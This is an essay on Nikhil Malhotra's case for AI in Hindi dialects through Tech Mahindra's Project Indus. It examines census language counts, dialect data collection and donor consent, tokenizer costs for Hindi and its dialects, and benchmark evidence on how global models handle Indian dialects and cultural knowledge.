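# Nikhil Malhotra on Indian dialects, language inclusion and bias in Western language models

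## Who Nikhil Malhotra is and why he argues for AI in India's dialects

Nikhil Malhotra is the Chief AI and Innovation Officer of Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT services company, and heads its research arm, Makers Lab. He has a master's degree in computing from the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology. Tech Mahindra's former chief executive, CP Gurnani, recalls in the company's *Happy 6th Birthday, Makers Lab* that the lab began in August 2014 on an unused kitchen floor at the Pune campus. Since 2023 Malhotra has led Project Indus, a series of language models for Hindi and its dialects. He argues that AI built mainly on English text shuts out Indians who speak those dialects and other poorly digitised languages.

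A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text, called its training text, to predict what comes next, which lets it write and answer questions. It reads and writes in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single bytes. A model usually does worse in languages that make up little of its training text. A low-resource language has little digital text, speech or test material for training and checking a model. Many Hindi dialects are low-resource even though millions of people speak them.

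### Languages, mother tongues and dialects

India's constitution lists 22 official or "scheduled" languages, but Indians report far more. According to the Office of the Registrar General, India's *Language* (2018), the 2011 census produced 19,569 raw entries for mother tongue. Officials checked these and reduced them to 1,369 mother tongues, and set aside another 1,474 names they could not classify. Of the 1,369, they listed the 270 with at least 10,000 speakers each and arrived at a total of 121 languages, including the 22 scheduled ones.

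Those around Malhotra use looser numbers. A February 2025 customer case study from Intel, whose processors run the Indus model, gives India 27 officially recognised languages, more than 1,600 dialects and, "unofficially", more than 19,000. The last figure appears to be the number of raw census entries, which are the names people gave before anyone had checked whether two names meant the same speech, so it is not a useful count of dialects.

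Linguists have no agreed test for telling a language from a dialect, and the census enumerators had instructions not to try. They wrote down whatever name a person gave, and officials later grouped the names into languages. They counted 528 million people as Hindi speakers, but only 322 million of them called their mother tongue Hindi. The other 206 million gave different names, including Bhojpuri (50.6 million), Chhattisgarhi (16.2 million) and Magahi (12.7 million). The India Forum's *India's Linguistic Diversity* argues that merging names and putting small languages in an "other" category makes minority languages invisible.

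Malhotra's use of "dialect" broadly follows the census grouping, but Project Indus also places Maithili and Dogri among the Hindi dialects. Both are separate scheduled languages, with 13.6 million and 2.6 million speakers respectively.

The sources on Malhotra also give different numbers of Hindi dialects. In 2023 Analytics India Magazine reported that the model would start with 40. Early in 2024 a second interview in the magazine said that more than 49 exist. Malhotra told Intel that people speak Hindi in "42-plus" dialects, of which the model covers 37. Some of the variation comes from confusing the dialects that exist with those the model handles, but none of the figures matches the census, which lists 55 mother tongues under Hindi besides Hindi itself.

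### From a TEDx talk to Project Indus

Malhotra was arguing for AI in India's dialects well before ChatGPT appeared. Thinkers360's *Nikhil Malhotra*, a speaker profile, dates his TEDx talk on neuroscience as an inspiration for AI to 24 February 2020. He hoped such AI would solve Indian problems, including how people could speak to machines in their own dialects. His team was then studying Sanskrit as a "base transliteration layer" for most Indian languages. Transliteration means writing the words of one language in the script of another, so the idea was presumably to pass many languages through one common form. The profile also includes the figure that 80% of Indians do not speak English, which he was still using four years later.

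Malhotra next turned to schooling with BHAML, the Bharat Markup Language editor, which lets students write code in an Indian language. "There is a need that India codes in the language of choice," he told the columnist Pranjal Sharma (2021), in *Learning to code in the mother tongue*. Sharma reported that the tool would eventually cover 27 mother tongues and 1,645 languages. By May 2023 it covered 11, according to Mahindra's *Think Coding in Your Native Language* (2023), a company article that also claims more than 50,000 regular student users. All 11, from Hindi and Marathi to Assamese, are scheduled languages, so BHAML had put his argument about English into practice but not his argument about dialects.

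Project Indus grew out of a public quarrel in June 2023. At an event in India, Rajan Anandan, a former Google executive, asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how an Indian start-up might build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others can build products. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that it was the start-ups' job to try anyway. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT Founder Reacts After Tech Mahindra CEO Accepts Dare* (2023), Gurnani quoted the "hopeless" part on Twitter and added "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". Altman replied that Gurnani had taken him out of context, because the question had been about competing with $10 million. NDTV's version of the question includes no sum. Altman added that he had no doubt Indian start-ups could do something new.

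Malhotra took on the project that same month, after returning from a trip to the United States and while still working on BHAML. He told Analytics India Magazine that the idea was about "how to start the language revolution". The quarrel, though, had been about money and national ability. Altman had not objected to models for Indian languages, and that same week he told Fortune (2023) that building local-language capabilities was important for OpenAI. Project Indus therefore began with two purposes: to serve people other models neglected and to prove that an Indian company could build such a model. Malhotra described the second to Intel as "a beacon to the world", a sign that a big IT services company could build a model from scratch, without basing it on ChatGPT or Meta's Llama.

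Supporting language inclusion does not require building models from the ground up. Kalika Bali, a researcher at Microsoft Research India, wanted AI tools to serve people who speak no English, but she argued against starting from scratch. In Context's 2023 article *India turns to AI to capture its 121 languages*, she said that collecting as much Indian-language data as went into a GPT model would take another ten years, and that developers should build layers on top of existing models instead.

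### The argument and its premises

Malhotra makes his case in interviews, a piece at a time. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Most Indians do not speak English.
2. Global technology firms serve India's main languages but not its dialects.
3. Services that people depend on, such as loans, farm advice and schooling, are moving onto AI systems.
4. Therefore people who are at ease only in a dialect lose access to those services, and endangered dialects lose a chance of survival.

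The 2011 census supports the claim about English more strongly than Malhotra states it. According to Imminent, the research centre of a translation company, about 260,000 Indians had English as a first language, 83.1 million as a second and 46.0 million as a third. Together they were about 129 million people, or 10.7% of the population, so nearly nine in ten Indians did not speak English, compared with the eight in ten that Malhotra cites. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, reports that of the roughly 520 million people whom the census groups under Hindi, about 32 million knew English as a second language and 3.2 million as a third, or just under 7% in total. Malhotra gave no source when he later told Intel that only 20% of people in smaller cities speak English. The national share has probably risen since 2011, but it would have to reach nearly five times its 2011 level before most Indians spoke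 English.

The figures, however, support a model that works in Hindi. The case for one that works in Bhojpuri or Kangri also depends on how many speakers of those dialects cannot comfortably use standard Hindi. The published figures do not show this, because they treat Hindi speakers as a single group that includes Bhojpuri speakers. Malhotra does not provide the number either, and this gap is the weakest point in the argument. He argues for dialects using his figure of 80%, which measures exclusion from English.

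Malhotra put his view of technology firms most carefully in 2025, when he told Intel that they "do a good job with the basic languages but don't cover the dialects". That fits Altman's 2023 description of GPT-4 as "pretty good" at the top 20 languages and "OK" at perhaps the top 100. But Fortune also reported that year that Google was developing a model for more than 100 Indian languages, well beyond the 22 scheduled ones. Indian firms have neglected dialects too. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) examined 28 models and found ten whose developers had trained or adapted them specifically for Indian languages. All ten covered Hindi, and the developers of most claimed coverage of about nine other languages. Sarvam 1, from an Indian start-up, covers ten, all of them scheduled. Developers in Bengaluru and California have tended to cover much the same languages, probably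 because there is too little digital text in the others.

There is good evidence that services are moving towards AI. Context reported in 2023 that a government-backed research centre, AI4Bharat, had launched a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about welfare schemes in several Indian languages, and that India's Supreme Court was using AI translation. Malhotra's colleague Prabhjinder Bedi went further in 2026, writing in Tech Mahindra's *Linguistic and Digital Equity Through AI* that AI chatbots and automated phone lines already deliver many public services. In October 2025, the Press Information Bureau's *22 Languages, Digitally Reimagined* promised that the government's AI platforms would support all 22 scheduled languages. That official list includes Maithili and Dogri but not Bhojpuri, which has more than three times as many speakers as the two together.

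Even so, a new chatbot leaves a dialect speaker worse off only if it replaces a service she could use before. If a bank adds a Hindi chatbot, her Hindi-speaking neighbour benefits, but she loses nothing unless the bank also removes its local clerk. Most of Malhotra's examples are of new benefits, such as a farmer asking his phone which pesticide to use, rather than services people have already lost.

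Access also depends on speech. Context notes that several Indian projects concentrate on voice because many Indians are not comfortable reading and writing. Tech Mahindra's *The Indus Project* describes the original plan for Indus, which was to build text generation first, then chat, and finally voice, so the first two phases would not have helped farmers who do not read.

### Access for speakers and survival for dialects

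Malhotra tends to mention the two benefits, inclusion and preservation, together. In 2023 he told Analytics India Magazine that the model "represents unrepresented languages and hence helps preserve them". In 2025 he told Intel that some of the dialects are endangered and that the team's first principle was to include them so as to preserve them.

A dialect model can improve access without helping preservation, or the reverse. Someone who speaks a dying dialect at home and Hindi everywhere else can apply for a loan through a Hindi chatbot, so a model of her dialect would not improve her access, though the recordings used to build it might be precious to linguists and to her grandchildren. A Bhojpuri speaker who knows no other language badly needs a model, but Bhojpuri has 50 million speakers and is unlikely to vanish soon. People's Archive of Rural India's *Language Atlas of India, 2011*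 suggests that the first situation is common among smaller languages, because bilingualism is low to moderate, at 11 to 40%, among speakers of scheduled languages, in contrast to speakers of the others. The Hindi dialects fall under a scheduled language, so this is only weak evidence about them.

Malhotra said in early 2024 that the aim was to serve languages of 100,000 to 200,000 speakers, and that most of the dialects were "on the endangered list". Seven of the mother tongues that the census groups under Hindi fall within that range, including Kulvi, Sirmauri and Gaddi, and together they have about 1.06 million speakers. The dialects he named in the same interview are mostly far larger. The census counts 8.0 million speakers of Khortha, 2.9 million of Hadauti, 763,000 of Nagpuri, 311,000 of Kudmali and 245,000 of Panch-Parganiya. A large language can still be in danger if parents stop passing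 it on, so he may still be right that most of the dialects are endangered. But the figures suggest that he had not decided whether the project was for small dialects or for populous ones that lack digital text, a choice that a developer with a fixed budget has to make. The project's page suggests the populous ones, since it promises to preserve dialects "spoken by many" that nobody has digitised.

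One of Malhotra's examples narrows the gap between the aims. According to Intel's case study, children often learn English at school but may still think in their native language, and Malhotra calls learning in that language one of the biggest uses for the model. If he is right, a dialect model would serve some bilingual speakers better than one in their second language. A trial in schools could measure how many would benefit and by how much.

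It is less clear how a language model would keep a dialect alive. A model can store and reproduce a dialect, but the dialect survives when people keep speaking it to their children. The linguist Peggy Mohan instead prioritises the major written languages. In *Give each major Indian written language the chance to shine*, a September 2026 interview with Ashutosh Kumar Thakur, she argues that each of them must become a means of expressing new ideas in science, technology and AI. That would direct effort to the languages that Malhotra says already get it. The Indian government runs a separate scheme to protect endangered languages alongside its AI platforms, and uses the scheme's digitised material to help train the AI models.

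## Finding dialect text and splitting it into tokens, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, Malhotra thought India had too little text for what he wanted to build. "Even Hindi data is fragmented," he told Analytics India Magazine, and he called the datasets for other Indian languages scarce and incomplete. The problem was worse for dialects, where he said the available material is mainly in YouTube videos and recorded speech, with some in printed books.

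One public collection supports Malhotra's point about the dialects. Khan and Khapra (2024), in *Indic LLM Suite*, describe Sangraha, a body of text that AI4Bharat assembled for the 22 scheduled languages. Its "verified" part, which comes mostly from websites that people had vetted, holds 12.6 billion tokens of Hindi, 14.6 million of Maithili and 60,000 of Dogri. Hindi has more than 860 times as much text as Maithili, and the Dogri text is about as long as a short novel. Sangraha has no Bhojpuri text because Bhojpuri is not a scheduled language.

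Malhotra seems to have underestimated how much text was available in Hindi itself. Analytics India Magazine's *Tech Mahindra to Launch OpenAI Rival 'Project Indus' Early Next Year* (2023) cites an Economic Times interview in which he said that at most 2.8 billion Hindi tokens were available. A few months later, AI4Bharat released more than four times that amount in verified Hindi alone. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, but a different tokenizer probably explains only part of the gap.

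### Where the Indus text came from

Makers Lab's model card for Indus divides the training text into three streams. The first is Hindi from the open web. Scripts collected it from news sites such as Amar Ujala, Jagran and Patrika, from Wikipedia, and from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

The second stream is English text translated into Hindi, which added a lot of Hindi but no dialect. The team compared three translation programs and chose AI4Bharat's IndicTrans2 to translate part of the Pile, a large English dataset for training language models. According to Analytics India Magazine, the team used translation because collecting enough good text by hand would have taken years.

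Dialect text, the third stream, took the most work. The team began with an online portal for *bhasha daan*, or "language donation". In August 2023 Mahindra's *Reviving India's linguistic heritage through Advanced AI* asked readers for a short audio phrase in their local dialect "or even in general Hindi", so some of the donations may contain no dialect. A visitor chose a dialect, listened to a sample and recorded a sentence anonymously. About 1,500 recordings arrived in the first two days, but donations then slowed, and the total was only 6,000 by late 2023.

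Malhotra then sent teams to collect samples in person. He told Analytics India Magazine that they went to Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and parts of Bihar, where they met professors. The magazine's earlier article lists Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Haryana and Jammu, so either there were several trips or the plan changed. Field workers also collected old books and other texts, which the team digitised. Tech Mahindra staff contributed too, at a camp on the Hyderabad campus and by sending everyday sentences to the portal. By February 2025, Intel put the online donations at 150,000.

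That is a respectable number of recordings but very little text. If each sample came to 20 tokens, a high estimate for one sentence, the whole set would make 3 million tokens, or about one in every 7,000 that Indus trained on. Someone would also have had to transcribe the recordings before a text model could learn from them. The model card mentions the books but not the recordings, and the books probably supplied more of the dialect text.

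The published totals are hard to reconcile. In late 2023 the team reported 1.2 terabytes of raw data. The model card lists over 500 GB of raw data and about 200 GB after cleaning, which produced 22 billion tokens. Intel (2024), in a white paper published with Tech Mahindra, reported that the same 22 billion tokens came from about 100 GB. The token count had more than doubled since early 2024, when Tech Mahindra described a smaller test version trained on 10 billion "pure Hindi + dialect tokens".

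None of these documents gives the dialects' share of the collection. According to the model card, the model covers 37 dialects, but the card names only Maithili, Bhojpuri, Magahi and Braj Bhasha as dialects the team gathered data for, and its list of supported languages has just Hindi, Bhojpuri, Maithili and Dogri. The white paper calls the collection the world's largest for Hindi and its dialects. That claim is doubtful for Hindi, since Sangraha already had 34.5 billion Hindi tokens, counting its translated and unchecked parts, and nobody outside the company can check it for the dialects.

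The shortage of text probably also limited the size of the model. Malhotra first planned a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. He estimated that it would need at least 100 billion tokens, or about 14 per parameter, so 22 billion tokens would not have been enough. The released model has 1.2 billion parameters and about 18 tokens for each. Intel says the model was deliberately kept small so that small businesses could run it, which may well also be true.

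### Giving a language away

Malhotra told Intel that the field teams found village elders hard to convince "because they were concerned about giving away their language". He treated this as a difficulty in collecting data, and did not say what the teams told the elders or offered them in return.

In *Language documentation needs community rights, consent, and recognition*, Panigrahi (2026) interviewed Taukeer Alam, who explained the worry more fully. Alam speaks Van Gujjari, the small language of a nomadic community in Uttarakhand. He wants people to record the language soon, because no one alive understands some of its folk songs. But he fears that once his community's knowledge of medicines and rituals is public, outsiders will market or misuse it, including through AI. He wants the community to keep rights over the material, and users to get its consent and acknowledge the source.

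The bhasha daan portal could hardly meet those conditions because it asked for no personal information. This protects donors' privacy, but the company cannot find them later to pay them, credit them or delete a recording at their request. Malhotra could fairly reply that an everyday sentence contains no secret knowledge and that donors got an open model in return. But Tech Mahindra also hoped to profit. Malhotra told Analytics India Magazine in 2023 that the company could use techniques from the model to benefit its customers.

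Karya is a non-profit in Bengaluru that sells language data to technology companies. Context reported in 2023 that it paid its speakers about $5 an hour, well above India's minimum wage, and recruited people living below the poverty line. Workers also own part of the data. According to TIME, when Karya resells a dataset, the proceeds go to the people who made it.

Indus could have afforded to pay for its recordings. At five seconds each, 150,000 samples make about 208 hours of speech. Karya's co-founder Safiya Husain told Context that an hour of speech data in Odia, the language of Odisha, sold for $40. At that price the donated recordings would have cost about $8,300, or 2% of the $400,000 that Tech Mahindra had spent on the project by early 2025. Recordings in dialects with few speakers might cost several times more, but the total would still be modest. Kalika Bali, the Microsoft researcher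 who opposed building models from scratch, also told Context that crowdsourcing "doesn't scale" unless organisers educate and pay contributors and make a specific effort to reach smaller languages. The portal's early months fit her view, though its later total shows that volunteers can still contribute a fair number of recordings.

By July 2026, Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers. That averages about $22 each, although many of those who signed up may have done little work. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* (2026) describes the scheme as still small and its royalties as thin. Workers receive royalties only if the data is sold again.

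VAANI, a project of the Indian Institute of Science, its technology park ARTPARK and Google, used Karya as one of its contractors. In *VAANI*, Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues (2026) report 31,255 hours of speech, about 150 times the estimate above for Indus, from 158,441 people in 105 languages. The project sampled by district instead of by language. In each district it recruited at least 800 residents aged 20 to 70, checked their addresses against identity documents, and recorded at most 15 minutes of speech from each. Coordinators showed people photographs and asked them to say whatever came to mind in the language they used at home.

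Unlike written prompts, the photographs work for people who cannot read. Kernel's *Our Languages, Our Data* describes an earlier Institute project that asked people to read sentences aloud. In Kishanganj district in Bihar, the older people knew the endangered local dialect best, but many could not read.

VAANI requires a consent form for every speaker and releases its data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. This secures individual consent better than an anonymous web form, but it does not give a community the lasting control that Alam asks for. VAANI's recordings are mostly in a few large languages and come from 165 districts, about a fifth of India's total. In *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India*, Project Vaani promises more than 150,000 hours across every district.

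VAANI also provides some of the best evidence for Malhotra's remark to Intel that "every 50 kilometers in India, you see the dialect change". Pulikodan and colleagues trained speech recognisers on Hindi from one state at a time and tested them on Hindi from the others. The recognisers generally made fewer errors on speech from nearby states than from distant ones.

But even VAANI yields little text. Transcribers have written out 2,043 hours of its recordings. At 150 words a minute, that is about 18 million words across all 105 languages, whereas Indus trained on 22 billion tokens. Recordings on this scale are enough to train a speech recogniser or adjust an existing model, but not to build a Bhojpuri language model from scratch.

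### How a tokenizer splits a Hindi sentence

After collecting text, a team has to split it into tokens. Most models, including Indus, use byte pair encoding. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (Brahma, Karthika and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as starting with single characters, finding the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merging that pair into a new token. The procedure repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen. In an English sample, "t" and "h" would merge early, and "th" and "e" soon after. In a Hindi sample, जा and ता would eventually merge into जाता, "goes". If the sample is nearly all English, English takes up most of the vocabulary and Hindi words stay split into smaller pieces.

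Some characters may be too rare in the sample to get a token. A tokenizer with byte fallback represents such a character by the separate bytes that computers use to store it. A plain Latin letter takes one byte, while a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three. Byte fallback lets the tokenizer handle any text, but a single Devanagari character may then need three tokens.

One of the everyday sentences that Malhotra asked employees to contribute was मैं घर से बाहर जाता हूँ ("main ghar se bahar jata hoon"), which means "I go out of the house". Both versions have six words, but the Hindi takes 59 bytes and the English takes 21. The Hindi has 18 characters, counting vowel signs and nasal marks separately, which take 54 bytes, and five spaces, which take one byte each. A tokenizer with a token for every word would need six tokens for either sentence, while one with no Devanagari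 in its vocabulary would need up to 59 for the Hindi.

Developers measure this with fertility, the average number of tokens per word. For the Hindi sentence, fertility ranges from 1 at best to nearly 10 at worst. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, found that GPT-4's tokenizer averaged about one Devanagari character per token, which implies roughly 20 tokens for this sentence and puts it between those extremes. Longer words take more tokens. *BHARATI* (2026) describes a tokenizer trained without Malayalam that used 20.5 tokens per Malayalam word. After its developers added Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada to the sample, it used no more than 2.62 tokens per word in any of its seven languages.

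Extra tokens cost money, because companies charge for their models by the token. They also cause delay, since a model writes its answer one token at a time, and they use up the context window, the fixed number of tokens that a model can take in at once. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, add that they use more energy. In the 2023 Analytics India Magazine article, the reporter also noted that Indian languages cost more in GPT models, but did not quote Malhotra on this. Early in 2024, Malhotra stressed that Indus would have tokenizers "only in Hindi".

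Malhotra's team gave the Indus tokenizer a vocabulary of 32,300 entries, about a third the size of GPT-4's. This was a sensible choice for a small model meant mainly for Hindi. A smaller vocabulary usually splits words into more tokens. When Brahma and colleagues trained tokenizers for 17 Indian languages together, the average number of tokens per word fell from 2.19 with 32,000 entries to 1.57 with 256,000. But their vocabularies had to cover 11 scripts, and the Indus vocabulary does not. A larger vocabulary would also use more of the model's parameters. Each entry has its own row of 2,048 numbers, so the current vocabulary takes up about 66 million of the model's 1.2 billion parameters. One as large as GPT-4o's, with 200,000 entries, would take up 410 million.

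Makers Lab gives no fertility figure, but the data volumes allow a rough guess. If all the cleaned text went into training and 200 GB became 22 billion tokens, each token covered about nine bytes, and the example sentence would take six or seven tokens. If the white paper's figure of 100 GB is right, the sentence would take 13. Fertility would be somewhat higher for ordinary prose, which has longer words. The 200 GB figure suggests a tokenizer that suits Hindi well, while the 100 GB figure suggests a rather poor one.

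### How far the penalty has shrunk

Since 2023 the larger developers have eliminated many of the extra tokens that Hindi text needs compared with English. Arimbur and colleagues ran 2,009 sentences, professionally translated into each language, through nine public tokenizers. The table shows how many tokens each language needed for every English token on the same tokenizer.

| Language | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
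|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Awadhi | 4.77 | 2.91 | 1.71 | 1.47 |
| Magahi | 4.69 | 2.89 | 1.71 | 1.47 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 4.68 | 2.92 | 1.74 | 1.50 |
| Maithili | 4.88 | 3.12 | 1.76 | 1.64 |
| Bhojpuri | 4.69 | 2.90 | 1.77 | 1.57 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 3.07 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.58 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 6.44 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI also uses the GPT-4o tokenizer for GPT-5, and DeepSeek's V4 models split ordinary text exactly as V3 does. The number of extra tokens Hindi needs compared with English fell by about 85% from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

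The dialects benefited almost as much as Hindi from GPT-4o's tokenizer, although OpenAI probably did little for them in particular. They share a script and many words with Hindi, so Bhojpuri needs only 13% more tokens than Hindi. This weakens the cost argument for a separate dialect model. GPT-4o may still write poor Bhojpuri, because quality depends on how much Bhojpuri it learned from.

The languages that now need many more tokens than English are those with their own scripts. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Odia needs five times as many tokens as English, and Santali, written in the Ol Chiki script, needs more than it did with GPT-4's. Sarvam's tokenizer handles both languages well, so the scripts themselves don't cause the problem.

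Fertility, the number of tokens per word, shows a similar divide between north and south India. With a shared vocabulary of 128,000 entries, Brahma and colleagues reached 1.30 for Hindi, 1.40 for Maithili and 2.24 for Malayalam. Malayalam and the other Dravidian languages of the south build long words out of many suffixes, so some of the difference will remain with any tokenizer. General-purpose models often do much worse. *When Data is Scarce, Prompt Smarter* (2025) measured 5.88 for Tamil and 4.58 for Malayalam on Meta's Llama 4, and found that Google's Gemini had the lowest fertility of the models it compared. In *Building a State-of-the-Art Indic Tokenizer for Nemotron 3 Nano*, Benki, Shankar and colleagues (2026) report 1.76 for Hindi and 4.75 for Telugu on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and 1.41 and 2.93 on Google's Gemma 3. Benki and the four co-authors work for Gnani.ai and NVIDIA, which have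 a product to promote, but the pattern matches the academic results.

Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari. According to Arimbur and colleagues, this cuts the token count by 60% on GPT-4's tokenizer but makes little difference on GPT-4o's. On the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, an earlier model built for Indian languages, it raises the count by 76%. A Hindi-only tokenizer like the one in Indus may have the same weakness, which would matter for people who type their dialect on a phone.

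The penalty may affect quality as well as cost. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tested how well models turn questions in Indian languages into database queries. Across 24 model-language pairs, accuracy tended to fall further below the English level when the question took more tokens, with a moderate correlation of 0.59. The link need not be causal, because a language with few tokens of its own has usually had little training text too. Llama did poorly in Hindi even though its tokenizer handled Hindi fairly well.

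The extra cost of using Hindi instead of English is now modest. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that an imaginary customer service line with 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about Rs 56,600 in English, Rs 89,100 in Hindi and Rs 283,600 in Odia. By the same method, Bhojpuri would cost about Rs 100,000. The choice of model affects the cost far more, since the Hindi service would cost only about Rs 4,700 on Sarvam's 105B model.

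A developer can also reduce the penalty without building a new model, by adding Indian-language tokens to an existing tokenizer and training the model to use them. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that this lowered fertility from 2.05 to 1.66 for Hindi and from 4.97 to 2.77 for Malayalam. When Malhotra's team built its tokenizer from scratch in 2023, the Hindi penalty on GPT-4 was close to fivefold, so the cost argument for doing so was much stronger than it would be now.

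## Whether English-centric models misrepresent India, 2023 to 2026

Malhotra has criticised global models for several years, always briefly, for giving answers that are wrong about India or insulting to the person asking. Early in 2024 he told Analytics India Magazine that GPT-4, Llama and other models underrepresent Indian languages. In February 2025 he told Intel that each country has its own cultural biases and "doesn't want another country's biases projected into their AI conversations". A year later, in a Tech Mahindra press release, he described global models as "often not designed for countries with deep linguistic and cultural diversity like India".

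He has given few worked examples, and none of these statements includes a question that a model mishandled or an answer that got India wrong. In *Building Sovereign Systems, Responsible AI Teams, & Leading IndiaAI's Next Wave*, a 2025 interview with Analytics Insight, he advised companies to track "bias detection metrics" but again gave no Indian example. His remark to Intel followed a mention of the language model that Tech Mahindra had built for Indonesia. Indonesians might apply his principle to that model and ask whose biases it carries.

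His complaint is too broad to test as a whole, but it contains three narrower claims: that models handle dialects worse than standard Hindi, that they have too little information about India or default to Western assumptions, and that they repeat stereotypes, including stereotypes about caste and religion. A model could fail on one of these and do well on the others.

### Dialects and standard Hindi

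Few tests cover Hindi dialects. *Bhaasha, Bhāṣā, Zaban* (Poria and Huang, 2025), a survey of research on South Asian languages since 2020, found Bhojpuri in only a few specialised datasets, each with fewer than 5,000 samples.

*INDIC-DIALECT* (Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt. Experts wrote 1,000 Hindi sentences on subjects from science to literature, and native speakers translated them into Odia and 11 dialects: four from Himachal Pradesh, three from Uttar Pradesh and four from Odisha. The Himachal dialects include Kulluvi and Sirmauri, which have about as many speakers as the dialects Malhotra said he wanted to serve.

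The team gave models one sentence at a time and asked them to name the dialect. It scored them by F1, which combines how often a model is right when it names a dialect with how many of that dialect's sentences it finds. GPT-4o scored 4.25 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.62. IndicBERT, a much smaller model from AI4Bharat, scored 89.75 after the team trained it further on 70% of the dialect sentences.

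These low scores are weak evidence of whether a dialect speaker would get a good answer. Many Hindi speakers could understand a sentence from Meerut without knowing that it came from there rather than from neighbouring Muzaffarnagar. The comparison also favoured the fine-tuned models, which had only 11 dialects to choose from, while GPT-4o and Gemini could name any dialect because the prompt did not list the options. In one of the paper's examples, the Meerut sentence is identical to the standard Hindi, so nobody could have identified its dialect.

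The benchmark includes a better test, in which a model picks the meaning of a dialect sentence from four options in the standard language. Sharma and colleagues report a score on it only for IndicBERT, which reached 77.54. They also did not run a matching test in standard Hindi, so their results cannot show how much worse a model performs when a user switches from Hindi to a dialect. One printed example hints that models can identify the topic of a dialect sentence but get the question wrong. For a Sirmauri sentence meaning "Do you have pets?", Gemini produced "Do you have any such animal with you?" and ChatGPT produced "Have you ever raised or kept an animal".

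Malhotra is probably right that general models handle small dialects worse than Hindi, since so little text exists in those dialects. But this experiment does not measure the gap, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. It does suggest that a small amount of training data can help a lot. A model fine-tuned on roughly 700 sentences per dialect translated from dialect into the standard language with a BLEU score of 46.57 out of 100. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. Adding a word-by-word dictionary translation to the input raised the score to 61.32.

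### Knowledge of India

In *Introducing IndQA* (2025), OpenAI describes its test of Indian cultural knowledge, for which 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. The subjects include food, law, religion and literature. For each question, the experts listed what a good answer should contain or avoid, with points for each item, and a model grades answers against that list. Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, gives scores of 34.9% for GPT-5, 34.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20.3% for GPT-4o and 12.1% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

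OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so GPT-5's score on IndQA does not mean that it gets two-thirds of Indian culture wrong. A test of American culture built the same way might produce equally low scores, and without one, IndQA cannot show that models know India less well than the United States. The trend is more informative, because GPT-5's score is nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's even though OpenAI used GPT-5 itself to remove some of the questions it could answer.

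In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models on plain facts instead. They drew 3,471 short questions from Indian textbooks, exam guides and reference books, and had a model translate them into 19 Indian languages. The most useful comparison among the six models is between two of similar size, Google's general-purpose Gemma 4 31B and Sarvam 30B, which its Indian developer trained on Indian-language text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

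| Subject | Gemma 4, English | Gemma 4, Hindi | Sarvam, English | Sarvam, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 65.2 | 69.9 | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| History | 65.1 | 68.4 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| Geography | 59.3 | 63.5 | 45.9 | 34.9 |
| Law | 50.8 | 62.3 | 31.2 | 28.3 |
| Sports | 38.1 | 43.6 | 34.1 | 24.9 |
| All nine subjects | 62.2 | 66.9 | 48.7 | 38.6 |

Google's Gemma did better than Sarvam in every subject. It scored higher in Hindi than in English, though it lost about five points in Tamil. Another Google model marked the answers, which might have helped Gemma, but when Jain and colleagues checked the English answers by simple text matching, Gemma still led Sarvam by nearly ten points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored far higher than either, with 86.9% in English, but the team had used it to write and check the questions.

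This result counts against the expectation that a model built in India will know India better, although Google's larger budget probably explains part of it. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) reports a contrary result from a smaller test, in which the Indian model Sarvam-M scored 60% on cultural knowledge, against 10% to 30% for four foreign models. All five scores are multiples of ten, so the test may have had as few as ten questions, in which case Sarvam-M beat the next-best model by three answers.

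Textbook facts about a culture are also easier for a model to learn, because so much English text repeats them. Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) gives an example of what textbooks leave out. The Ho people of Jharkhand cook the yellow flowers of the amaltas tree, which they call *hari ba*. When someone asked an AI model for a recipe for *hari ba subzi*, it treated the name as a misspelling and explained how to stir-fry vegetables. The model may have been able to give a recipe for the flowers under another name.

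The example supports Malhotra's general point but fits poorly with his description of biases as belonging to countries, because a Hindi-first model could fail a Ho speaker just as an American one does. Ho is not a form of Hindi, and one speaker told Shaastra that her language is in danger of being erased by Hindi and Santhali, which young people find easier to use online.

The evidence that models assume Western defaults is thinner. IndQA and IndicQuest measure what a model knows when asked about India, but not what it assumes when the user doesn't mention a country. Manu Chopra, a co-founder of Karya, gave Shaastra the example of a model recommending Tylenol, an American brand of painkiller, to a farmer in rural India. In the same article, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who directs the government-funded BharatGen project, argued that Western text carries assumptions about individual agency and social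 relationships. That is plausible, but he offered no measurement. Researchers could measure such assumptions by asking models everyday questions in Hindi, without naming a country, and counting how many of the answers would work in India.

### Caste and religious stereotypes

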